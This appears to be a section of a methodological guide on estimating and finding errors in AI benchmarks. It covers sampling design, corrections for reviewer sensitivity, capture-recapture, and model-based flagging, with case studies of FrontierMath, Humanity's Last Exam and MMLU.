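Suppose a benchmark has 25,000 items from digital PDFs, of which 1% are bad, and 5,000 from scans, of which 10% are bad. The overall error rate is 2.5%. A simple random sample of 300 items estimates it with a standard error of 0.90 percentage points. Sampling each group in proportion to its size, with 250 digital and 50 scanned items, lowers the standard error only to 0.88. The best split is 187 digital and 113 scanned, which lowers it to 0.77. This split makes each group's sample proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)),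 where *p* is the group's error rate, so the auditor needs a rough guess of the error rates beforehand.

Stratifying therefore improves the estimate of the overall error rate only slightly. The better reason to do it is that it guarantees enough scanned items to estimate their error rate separately. If that rate turns out to be ten times higher than the rate for other items, the builder can work on fixing the scans.

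Ovcharov's set shows how unevenly errors can be spread across groups. The questions come from five PDFs, one on general law and four on specialist areas. At its default setting, the table parser lost the spaces between words in 489 items, 354 of them from the criminal law document. An auditor sampling each document separately would quickly see where the problem was.

It also makes sense to stratify the sample by subject if people will quote scores by subject, but that takes a lot of reviewing. To show that each of the 148 subjects in the Taiwanese set has an error rate below 1%, reviewers would need to read about 40,000 items without finding an error.

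When a spot check samples the same number of questions from each subject, the overall error rate has to weight each subject by its size. The MMLU reviewers read 100 questions from each subject, including professional law, the largest. They found 18 faulty law questions, which gives a Wilson interval of 12% to 27%, so law may have between 180 and 410 of the estimated 900 faulty questions in MMLU. If they had sampled in proportion to subject size, about 620 of the 5,700 questions they read would have been from law, and the overall estimate would have been more precise.

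Auditors can also group items by whether an AI model flags them, then sample from each group. *BenchMarker* (2026) does this because a simple random sample might miss rare flaws. GPT-5 first judged the questions, and the team then drew up to ten flagged and ten unflagged questions per dataset for each kind of flaw. This finds more bad items, but their share of the sample no longer estimates their share of the whole set. Mohl and colleagues also sampled flagged and unflagged cases separately, and they correct for this by weighting each sampled case by the number of cases it represents.

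Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 30,000 items. Reviewers read 50 flagged items and find 30 bad ones, then read 50 unflagged items and find one. Of the items they read, 31% are bad. Weighting each group by its size gives about 600 bad items in the flagged group and 580 in the unflagged group, for an overall error rate of 3.9%. About half of that estimate rests on the one bad unflagged item, so the reviewers should read far more unflagged items before trusting it.

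### Samples that aren't random

Checking only the first 50 items can give a misleading error rate, because files usually keep the order of their sources. The first 2,000 items in Ovcharov's file are 74% administrative law, and he advises users to "stratify rather than slice". If the first 50 items all come from one exam paper and *r* = 0.5, they give about as much information as two independent items. The developers also probably had the first papers open while they wrote the parser, so those papers may have the fewest errors in the set.

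The same objection applies to Truong and colleagues' published check of GSM8K, which covered the first 100 questions. That is fine if the file is in random order, but readers have to trust that it is.

Choosing easy items is worse, because harder items tend to have more errors. In the finance exam set, for example, missing context was far more common in the hard questions than in the easy ones. Broken questions look hard because models fail them. A reviewer who picks questions they can solve quickly therefore avoids the broken ones without meaning to.

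A random sample can also become a convenience sample during the review. If a reviewer can't judge 20 of 100 olympiad problems and replaces them with easier ones, the estimate covers only problems that the reviewer can judge. It's better to report the 20 as unresolved. If the other 80 are clean, the share of bad items in the sample is between 0% and 20%.

Redrawing can also spoil a sample. If 2.95% of a benchmark's items are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain no bad items about 5% of the time. A builder who draws ten such samples and reports the best one has a 40% chance of reporting one with no bad items. Redrawing is harder to hide if the builder fixes the random seed before anyone looks at the items and publishes it.

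*SALUS* compared its sample with the full set by difficulty and by database, and found no significant difference in either. This check can help catch a mistake in the drawing, but it can't show that a sample is unbiased, although the paper suggests it can. A hand-picked sample could have the right mix of difficulties and still leave out the messy tasks. The *SALUS* sample is trustworthy because it was drawn at random.

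### What a sample leaves open

A spot check doesn't identify the bad items outside the sample. The 68 faulty tasks that *SALUS* found in BIRD suggest about 450 more among the 1,334 tasks that the reviewers didn't read. Repairing the 68 would lower the error rate of the whole set only from about 34% to 30%. The BIRD team revised the benchmark in November 2025 after its own manual review, but changed only 21 of the 68 tasks.

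If a random sample of 100 items from a set of 30,000 contains three errors, the whole set has an estimated 900. Fixing only those three would leave nearly 900 if the estimate is right. The three are mainly useful for finding others. If one of them has a lost exponent, for example, a builder can search the whole set for similar cases.

A sample can also miss a rare type of error. If 30 of the 30,000 items have lost an exponent, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including any of them. Ovcharov lists five questions that were already malformed in the official documents, one with a blank option and four with two identical options. A random sample of 200 from his set would have about an 8% chance of containing any of the five. A few lines of code that check for blank or repeated options can find all of them.

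The estimate also covers only the kinds of error that the check can detect. Ovcharov compared two extractions but ignored spaces, because the programs joined broken lines differently. The comparison flagged 192 items but missed the 489 with lost spaces, which a larger sample would not have revealed.

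## How many errors does a reviewer overlook in the questions they do check?

A random sample protects against an unlucky or biased choice of items, but not against a reviewer who passes a bad item. If reviewers overlook half of the bad items, the estimated error rate is half the true rate, and a larger sample doesn't help. Even reading all 30,000 items of a benchmark, which removes sampling error, would give the same wrong figure.

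### Correcting an observed error rate

Reviewer sensitivity, *S*, is the share of truly bad items that a reviewer recognises as bad. Reviewers also flag sound items, for example when they make a mistake in solving the problem. Let *F* be the share of sound items that they flag. If the true error rate is *p*, the bad items add *Sp* to the observed rate *q* and the sound ones add *F*(1 − *p*):

*q* = *Sp* + *F*(1 − *p*)

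Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose reviewers flag 5% of a sample, recognise half of the bad items and never flag a sound one. The true rate is then 0.05/0.5 = 10%, and a set of 30,000 items has about 3,000 bad ones instead of 1,500. The table gives the true rate behind an observed 5% for other values of *S* and *F*:

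| Sensitivity | No false alarms | 1% of sound items flagged | 2% of sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 23.1% |

False alarms matter because most items are sound, so even a small *F* produces many of them. Removing them takes fairly little work, since a second person has to recheck only the flagged items. If reviewers flag 5% of the items, finding the errors they overlooked means rechecking the other 95%.

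The correction also applies to a clean sample. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 100 random items, the upper bound of 2.95% covers only the errors this reviewer can recognise. At a sensitivity of 50%, the bound on all errors is 5.9%, and the reviewer needs 598 clean items instead of 299 to show that the true rate is below 1%.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's reported error rate for FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 42% in nineteen months. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems, and other mathematicians checked each one for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems. They considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks and promised more expert review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

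In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI gave its original estimate that 7% of the problems had errors and used 10% as a conservative figure. It counted a problem as erroneous if the statement had a fatal ambiguity or if something was wrong with the answer key or the program that checks answers. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

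The data in that article were also compatible with a much higher error rate. Models had solved 165 of 290 problems at least once across all the runs that Epoch AI had collected. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer key by luck, and the solved problems were probably sound. The other 125 (43%) could have been either too hard or broken. Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many more attempts. It allowed for errors in another 10% and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for those models.

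In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which makes 147 of 350, or 42%:

| Part of FrontierMath | Before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
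| Tier 4, the hardest problems | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If a third of the problems already had fatal errors in 2024, the second reviewers, who found such errors in 5% of problems, caught only about 15% of the bad ones. That share would be 21% if the original estimate were 7%, and 12% if the estimate were 5% and the true rate 42%. Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the subsample had only 20 problems, the probability of it containing at most one bad problem would be about 0.3% at a true rate of one third.

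These sensitivities are rough, though, because the 2024 and 2026 figures do not measure quite the same thing. The subsample came from an early version, and Epoch AI expanded the set later. If the newer problems had more errors, the 2024 reviewers had a sensitivity above 15%. An "error requiring correction", a "fatal error" and a problem that changed in version 2 could also be three different standards, and some of the 135 corrections may have been small. But it would take a very large difference in standards to explain a rise from 5% to 42%.

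FrontierMath's problems also weren't extracted from PDFs, so its error rate can't be applied to an extracted benchmark. Its reviewers' low sensitivity is more relevant. A reviewer who would need hours or days to solve a problem probably follows the written solution instead, and it is hard to see a subtle mistake in a good mathematician's solution or a source error in an olympiad booklet. Extraction errors are easier to catch because reviewers can compare each item with its page.

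### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects, also written by hand. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, offering $500,000 in prizes and accepting only questions that leading AI models got wrong (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

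A filter like this lets through almost every question with a wrong key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If the attempts had been 70,000 different questions, 3% of them with wrong keys, nearly all of those 2,100 would have passed, making up about 16% of the 13,000. The real proportion is unknown, partly because contributors could revise a question and try again. Any extracted benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail will concentrate its errors in the same way.

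Human reviewers with graduate degrees had to catch whatever the filter let through. Phan and colleagues told them to spend three to five minutes on each question and did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take longer than five minutes. The reviewers mainly judged whether a question met the guidelines. The time limit is understandable, because reading 13,000 questions once at five minutes each takes almost 1,100 hours, but it meant that the review could not find many wrong answers.

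In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers* describes the check as combining human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

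The benchmark's makers replied in a revised preprint and in the version that *Nature* published, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026). Before release, they had recruited students from top American universities to fully solve samples of the questions. Organisers, question authors and auditors then discussed each reported error until they agreed. After two rounds of audits and corrections, the makers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%. This rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as bad.

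The reply lists three things that make such audits difficult:

- A reviewer sometimes knew of a decisive fact, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.
- Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for sources that prove an answer.

Reviewers can miss facts, which is a good reason to use several. If the 18% error rate is right, at least one reviewer raised a false alarm on 7 of every 82 sound questions, or 8.5%. Contributors' reliance on their own experiments explains why an answer might be absent from the literature, but FutureHouse reported answers that conflict with the literature. Confusion over plausible answers can affect only multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the set.

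The discussion procedure can only remove flags, so nobody discusses an error that all the reviewers overlook. Question authors also took part, and they presumably tend to defend their answers.

How to combine several opinions can matter as much as how good the reviewers are. Suppose 20% of the questions are bad, and each reviewer recognises 60% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If three such reviewers work independently, the observed rate depends heavily on the rule:

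| An item counts as bad if | Sensitivity | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer objects | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| at least one of three objects | 94% | 14% | 30% |
| at least two of three object | 65% | 0.7% | 14% |

The same three reviewers could therefore report 14% or 30% for the same questions. Requiring two objections almost eliminates false alarms but catches barely more of the real errors than one reviewer would.

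In a larger revision from Alibaba, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), outside experts checked each question, answer and worked solution. AI models then attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged. Two independent expert teams proposed repairs for the rest where they could, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain" because, for example, they need rarer expertise or an assumption that the question doesn't state.

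Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which most graders never use, so the total is not an error rate. The number that changed a question's text or answer can be roughly estimated from the scores. For five of the seven models in the comparison, the gain on the whole set was 26% of the gain on the questions whose text or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly 26% of the questions had such a change. Another 28% are uncertain, so the share of bad questions could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half.

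Some of the corrections are debatable. One computer science question is about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a slower model accepts or rejects each word. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1, because a graphics chip rounds numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but the original answer can be right in practice. The question might be better described as ambiguous than as having a wrong answer key. A chemistry question had a clearer error. Its molecular masses contradicted one another, so it had no solution, and only a reviewer who did the arithmetic would have noticed.

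### Solving the question before seeing the key

A reviewer who reads a worked solution first tends to follow its reasoning and may accept a plausible mistake. Solving the question first gives the reviewer an independent answer to compare with the key. The auditors of Humanity's Last Exam fully solved the questions they sampled, and solving also revealed the three ambiguous questions in Omni-MATH.

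Auditors can also use solving first to measure how many errors ordinary reading misses. An auditor can draw 200 random items, have one group read them with the keys visible, and have another group solve them. If the solvers find 20 confirmed errors and the readers find 8 of those, the readers' sensitivity is about 40%. This assumes that the solvers found every error, so the true sensitivity is probably lower. Solvers can miss an extraction error because a question that has lost its last condition may still have the same answer, or because they silently fill in a missing exponent and get the original answer.

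This method is slow for hard questions. Solving 200 school exam questions takes a few days, but solving 200 olympiad problems could take months. An auditor can instead ask reviewers to solve a small subsample and use the result to correct the error rate found in the larger sample.

### Reviewing the same items twice

A second reviewer can estimate how many errors the first one missed, but only if they don't know the first reviewer's verdicts and they read the items the first reviewer passed as well as the flagged ones.

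Five PhD students and some industry engineers led a review of the development set of BIRD, the database-query benchmark, using a year of user feedback. They changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks in the *SALUS* sample, so the review's sensitivity was at most 31%, and lower if some of the changes did not fix the problem. A person reading a task may have higher sensitivity than the review as a whole, since the reviewers may not have read every task closely. Two other teams counted errors in the same development set and found 106 and 768. Different definitions of an error explain part of that gap, but it is very unlikely that both teams had high sensitivity.

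Omni-MATH gives a milder result. Its builders read the whole set and removed 53 problems, and Ballon and colleagues' mathematician later found 25 more that should be removed. The first reading caught at most 53 of 78, or 68%, and those 53 had conspicuous faults, such as being empty or duplicated.

### Planting defects

A planted defect is an error that an auditor inserts on purpose. Reviewers don't know which items contain one, so the share they catch directly measures their sensitivity. Huang and colleagues used planted defects to choose between AI judges, and the method works for people too.

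Suppose an auditor mixes 40 damaged items into a random sample of 200 ordinary ones. The reviewer flags 24 of the 40, a sensitivity of 60%, and finds real errors in nine of the 200, an observed rate of 4.5%. Dividing the observed rate by the sensitivity gives a corrected rate of 7.5%. With only 40 planted defects, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 75%, so the corrected rate could be between about 6% and 10%. Sampling error in the nine out of 200 makes that range wider still.

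The planted errors should resemble the real ones. An auditor can turn 10⁵ into 105, delete a figure, shift the answer key by one question, cut a problem's last condition or pair a problem with the next one's solution. Planting only conspicuous errors, such as text full of stray symbols, makes the reviewer seem more accurate than they are. Planting too many may have the same effect, because people search harder when they keep finding errors. The auditor should plant the errors in a copy of the benchmark and keep a list of them, so that none end up in the published version.

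One sensitivity for all errors can be misleading, because reviewers may be excellent at spotting missing figures and poor at spotting wrong keys. In this constructed example, the auditor plants 20 defects of each kind, and the reviewer also reads 500 ordinary items:

| Kind of error | Planted defects caught | Sensitivity | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing figure | 19 of 20 | 95% | 10 | 10.5 |
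| Lost exponent | 12 of 20 | 60% | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong key | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3 | 20 |
| All | 34 of 60 | 57% | 19 | 40.5 |

The reviewer finds 19 real errors, a rate of 3.8%. Dividing that rate by the reviewer's average sensitivity of 57% gives 6.7%. Correcting for each kind of error separately gives 8.1%, and wrong keys go from the rarest kind to the most common. The figure for wrong keys is very uncertain because it is based on three planted defects and three real ones.

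### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between the errors two reviewers find, without planting any errors. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two reviewers read the same items independently. Anna finds 12 bad items, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Anna's 12, which suggests he recognises half of all bad items. Since he found 10, there should be about 20 bad items in total. Together they found 16 different items, so about four remain that neither noticed.

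The general formula follows from the sensitivities. If the items contain *N* errors, Anna finds *S*ₐ*N* of them and Ben finds *S*ᵦ*N*. If the two are independent, they share *S*ₐ*S*ᵦ*N*. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap cancels both sensitivities and leaves *N*:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The estimate is rough when the counts are small. If Anna and Ben had shared four finds instead of six, it would have been 30 instead of 20. The reviewers also have to confirm each error before counting it, because they rarely raise the same false alarm, and unshared false alarms inflate the estimate. If three of Anna's unshared finds and two of Ben's were false alarms, the estimate should have been 9 × 8 / 6 = 12.

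The method underestimates the number of errors when both reviewers overlook the same kind. Suppose the set has 40 bad items. Twenty have visible damage, such as garbled text or a missing figure, and the other 20 have wrong keys that only a solver would notice. Anna and Ben both read the items without solving them. Anna finds 12 of the damaged items, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimate is 20 again, because it leaves out the 20 wrong keys.

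Milder differences between items also bias the result. Here are four cases with 40 bad items, in which each reviewer finds 20 on average:

| Chance of recognising a bad item | Average overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| both reviewers: 50% for every item | 10 | 40 |
| both: 90% for 20 easy items, 10% for 20 hard ones | 16.4 | 24 |
| both: 100% for 20 easy items, 0% for 20 hard ones | 20 | 20 |
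| one: 90% for 20 items and 10% for the rest; the other: the reverse | 3.6 | 111 |

In the second case, each reviewer catches half of the bad items but appears to catch 82%, because both find mostly the same easy ones. Their high agreement can be mistaken for a sign of quality. Two people with the same training, instructions and time limit are likely to overlap in this way, so their estimate of the total number of errors is best treated as a minimum.

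The last case might happen if one reviewer compares items with the PDF pages and the other solves them. They find mostly different errors, and the small overlap makes the estimate far too high. Two reviewers using different methods still find more errors together, about 36 of the 40, compared with 24 in the second case. To estimate how many are left, the auditor needs at least two people using each method and a separate calculation for each kind of error.

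## Can bad questions be found without an expert reading every one?

An expert can find some bad questions by reading only a short list of suspects, picked from thousands of questions using models' answers, repeated questions and statistical tests. On some benchmarks, most of the suspects turn out to be bad. But these methods also miss many bad questions, and you can't tell how many from the list alone.

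### Strong models that agree on a different answer

If a dozen strong models all answer B and the answer key says C, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong. An auditor can look for such cases without knowing the subject. The models' answers often exist already, because benchmark builders run models to publish scores.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a 1 December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Gema and colleagues had already identified 34 of these keys as wrong in their review of MMLU. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six cases unresolved. At least 63 of the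 69 keys (91%) were therefore wrong.

One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds its price to consumption and subtracts the same amount from net exports.

The models' shared answer was correct for 61 of the 63 wrong keys. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other. A program that replaced each disputed key with the models' answer would have left both questions with wrong keys.

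The method misses more wrong keys than it finds. Gema and colleagues had corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the old key in only 34 of those (40%). The models found 63 wrong keys in total, including these 34, so the capture-recapture formula gives a rough total of 85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158 wrong keys. Human review and the models together found 114. The estimate assumes that the annotators had read all 5,406 questions. The formula usually gives too low a total, so the true number is probably higher.

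Flagging only questions where models agree on one wrong answer is a much stricter test than flagging every question that all models fail. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. Six of those seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. In most of the other questions, the key was right and the question was just hard.

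A looser rule can still work if someone checks the original document. *Beyond Accuracy* flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys in a high-school exam this way. The other questions with scores near zero were difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question.

### When models share mistakes

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a bad question when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested this with three fairly small models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. After the team shuffled the answers among the questions, the figure was 26% to 27%. Two models that both miss a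 good question will therefore usually agree on the wrong answer.

The models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 134 questions (8.9%), though on 17 of these only two of the three models had given a readable answer. Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 "candidates" because nobody has reviewed them. The share is similar to the error rate that another team found by re-annotating MMStar, but this doesn't show that the same questions are wrong. Candidates are most common among questions about fine visual details (14.4%), where small models are also likely to misread an image in the same way.

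The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions have a wrong key, and the models unanimously disagree with the key on 40% of them, which gives 80 correct flags. If the models share a mistake on only 0.1% of the 9,800 sound questions, there are about 10 false flags, and 89% of all flags are correct. If weaker models share a mistake on 5% of the sound questions, there are 490 false flags, and only 14% of all flags are correct. Yue and Vance's models produced at most six false flags in more than 5,000 questions, which is close to the first case.

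Several answers from one weak model are even less reliable than answers from several weak models. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of medical questions, depending on the benchmark. By the answer key, 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong, or 8% to 12% of all questions. Some of the keys may be wrong, but probably not that many. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it retrieved evidence against its answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. An auditor could use this to drop a few false flags, but most shared mistakes would remain.

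Stronger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 94 questions from a clinical question set on which at least eight of 12 models had agreed on an answer different from the key. An AI auditor and a second AI reviewer rejected the key in 59 of them.

Comparing models' answers with the key would miss some bad questions even if the models never shared a mistake. If a question has lost an exponent but the models remember the original answer, they agree with the key. MMLU has also been online for years, so models may have learned some of its wrong answers. If a question's figure is missing, models have to guess, and their guesses usually differ. If a question has two correct options, the models may all choose the one in the key.

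The question format also matters. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two models that miss it must give the same one. Degtiarev and colleagues also ran their program on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes/no questions. The program looks for option letters, so it couldn't read the answers, and the team concluded that the method doesn't apply to this format.

Bugs in the auditing program can also hide errors. An early version of this program sometimes stored the benchmark's key as the model's answer. This made models seem to agree with keys they had contradicted, so the program found only 12 unanimous conflicts instead of 134.

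Counting flags per source document can make the method more useful for extracted benchmarks. If the answer grid of an 80-question paper has shifted by one place, about 60 of its keys are wrong. Even if the models agree on the right answer to only half of those 60, that paper gets 30 flags, while most get none or one. An auditor can then open that paper's answer sheet and fix all 60 keys at once.

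### Questions that weaker models answer better

Truong and colleagues use a method from the statistics of school testing, which needs only a record of which models got which questions right. In a constructed example, eight models take a test. A 1 means that the model's answer matched the key:

| Model | Score on the whole test | A sound question | A question with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 0 |
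| B | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 85% | 1 | 0 |
| D | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| E | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| F | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| G | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| H | 40% | 0 | 1 |

Strong models usually answer the last question correctly but get no credit because its key is wrong. Weaker models guess more, and sometimes their guess matches the key.

The item-total correlation measures whether models that do well on the whole test also do well on a given question. It is +0.66 for the sound question and −0.47 for the one with the wrong answer key.

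Another approach compares questions in pairs. In one pair, one model got both questions right, five got only the sound one right, two got only the other one right, and none got both wrong. The product of the first and last counts (1 × 0 = 0) minus the product of the middle two (5 × 2 = 10) is −10. The negative result means that models that got one question right tended to get the other wrong.

The tetrachoric correlation always has the same sign as this number. It assumes that each right or wrong answer depends on whether a hidden continuous quantity passes a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the two questions' hidden quantities. Truong and colleagues average each question's tetrachoric correlations with all the others. A third measure, the scalability coefficient, adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with random variation.

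The argument that sound questions should not have negative values starts from a common practice. People who summarise a model by its average score assume that this score contains everything the test reveals about the model's ability. If that is true, and the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*))

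Here *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with *θ* for every question, so the correlation across models between results on any two questions can't be negative. A negative estimate means that a question doesn't fit the assumptions or that the sample of models is too small.

The team collected results for nine benchmarks from the public leaderboard HELM, with 40 to 91 models each. For each benchmark, experts read the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. The highest of the nine results was 42 flawed questions out of 50 (84%), counting grader errors and ambiguous wording as well as wrong answer keys. The earlier annotation of GSM8K found 88 bad questions in 997, so 50 random questions would include about four. The expert who reviewed GSM8K also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier annotators had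 missed.

The method can find flaws that a reader might not think of. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, includes a request, written in slang, for a story about a scheming female entrepreneur, with "bird" used to mean a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

In the GSM8K test, the lists from all three measures had many bad questions near the top and few further down, but the measures didn't all flag the same questions. Reading only the questions that all three flagged was the fastest way to find bad ones, but reading every question that any of them flagged found more in total.

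Correlation can't flag a question that every model gets wrong, because the scores on it don't vary. This matters most for benchmarks with open answers. If an olympiad problem is stored with the solution to another problem, models are very unlikely to guess the stored answer, so they all score 0 and the problem looks very hard. The same happens when a figure is missing and the answer is a number.

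Sound questions can also look suspicious if they test a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. Truong and colleagues show that correlations can be negative when a benchmark measures several abilities. In the Taiwanese exam set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 97% to 98% on clinical medicine and 43% to 50% on some law subjects. If other models are better at law than at medicine, a good law question could correlate negatively with the medical questions. Calculating the statistics by subject should reduce this problem.

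The number of models needed is a bigger obstacle for a new benchmark. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training add little information. For MathNet's 30,676 problems, 60 models would produce about 1.8 million answers, and an AI model would have to grade them. The method takes less work for a benchmark that already has a large leaderboard.

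### Repeated questions with different answers

Exam boards reuse questions, so a program can find the repeats and compare their answers without any model, as Huang and colleagues did with the Taiwanese papers. Their program combined each question's text with its options in sorted order, so it could recognise a question even if the options had been reordered.

The comparison has to use the text of the answer, because the letter depends on the order of the options. Suppose the same chemistry question appears in two years:

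| Year | A | B | C | D | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | C |
| 2019 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | A |

The letters differ, but the answer is 7 both times. If the 2019 key were C, the letters would match but the answers would be 7 and 5, so comparing letters would miss a real conflict.

When Huang and colleagues checked TMMLU+, the earlier Taiwanese benchmark, they mistakenly compared the answer letters of repeated questions instead of the answer texts. Comparing letters gave 322 conflicts in 821 groups of repeated questions. Comparing texts left one, a question about polymers whose answer was "5" in one copy and "7" in the other.

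Text comparison also produces false conflicts, though far fewer. Of the 27 apparent conflicts in the Taiwanese exam papers, nine came only from differences in spacing or punctuation, such as "NaI(Tl)" and "NaI (Tl)". In another, the examiners had rewritten the options. The two real conflicts are about what fraction of a ship's cargo belongs in the lower hold and whether a magnetic sensor produces a sine wave or a square wave.

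The remaining 15 revealed bad items rather than key errors. Fourteen depended on a missing figure and one on a missing case description, so each key could be correct for its own figure or case. An auditor can therefore use conflicting keys to find a missing figure, and from there find other questions with the same problem.

Most questions have no copy to compare them with. Even if each of the 31,312 groups of repeats left one question in the published set, those questions would make up only about 12% of its 255,854 questions.

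A program that groups only questions with identical text will also miss some extraction errors. If one copy has 2¹⁰ and another has 210, it won't group them. NFKC normalisation, which Huang and colleagues used to match questions in TMMLU+, turns raised digits into ordinary ones, so a program that applies it first may group the two copies but treat them as identical. To find a lost exponent, an auditor would have to look for nearly identical questions and read the places where the original texts differ.

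Comparing similar questions can also reveal inconsistent answer keys. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* reports that the first version of its benchmark had 287 questions beginning "how many". When the thing to be counted was absent, the key was 0 for 14 questions and "Not answerable" for 56, though some of these questions had almost the same form. A model that consistently gave either answer would lose points on some of them. The benchmark also included one question twice, with the answer 46% in one copy and "Not answerable" in the other. The 46% figure is on page 97 of the document.

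### Detectors that learn from the labels they check

Machine learning has general-purpose tools for finding wrong labels, and one has been tested using a very large human review. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, each labeled as one of 16 types, such as letter, memo or invoice. Seven student volunteers read every page over about two years. They and the project lead found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

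The tool uses confident learning. It trains a model on part of the data, estimates the probability of each label on the remaining pages with that model, and flags a page if the model confidently predicts a different label. Larson and Leach tried it with 11 models on the 40,000 test pages, where the human review had found 4,719 wrong or uncertain labels (11.8%).

| | Range over the 11 models |
|---|---|
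| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0% to 6.0% |
| Flags that were correct | 39.7% to 57.1% |
| Wrong labels found | 10.5% to 22.8% |

Pages the tool flagged were three to five times as likely to have a wrong label as random pages, so the flags saved reading time. But the tool found less than a quarter of the wrong labels, and its estimate of the error rate was far too low.

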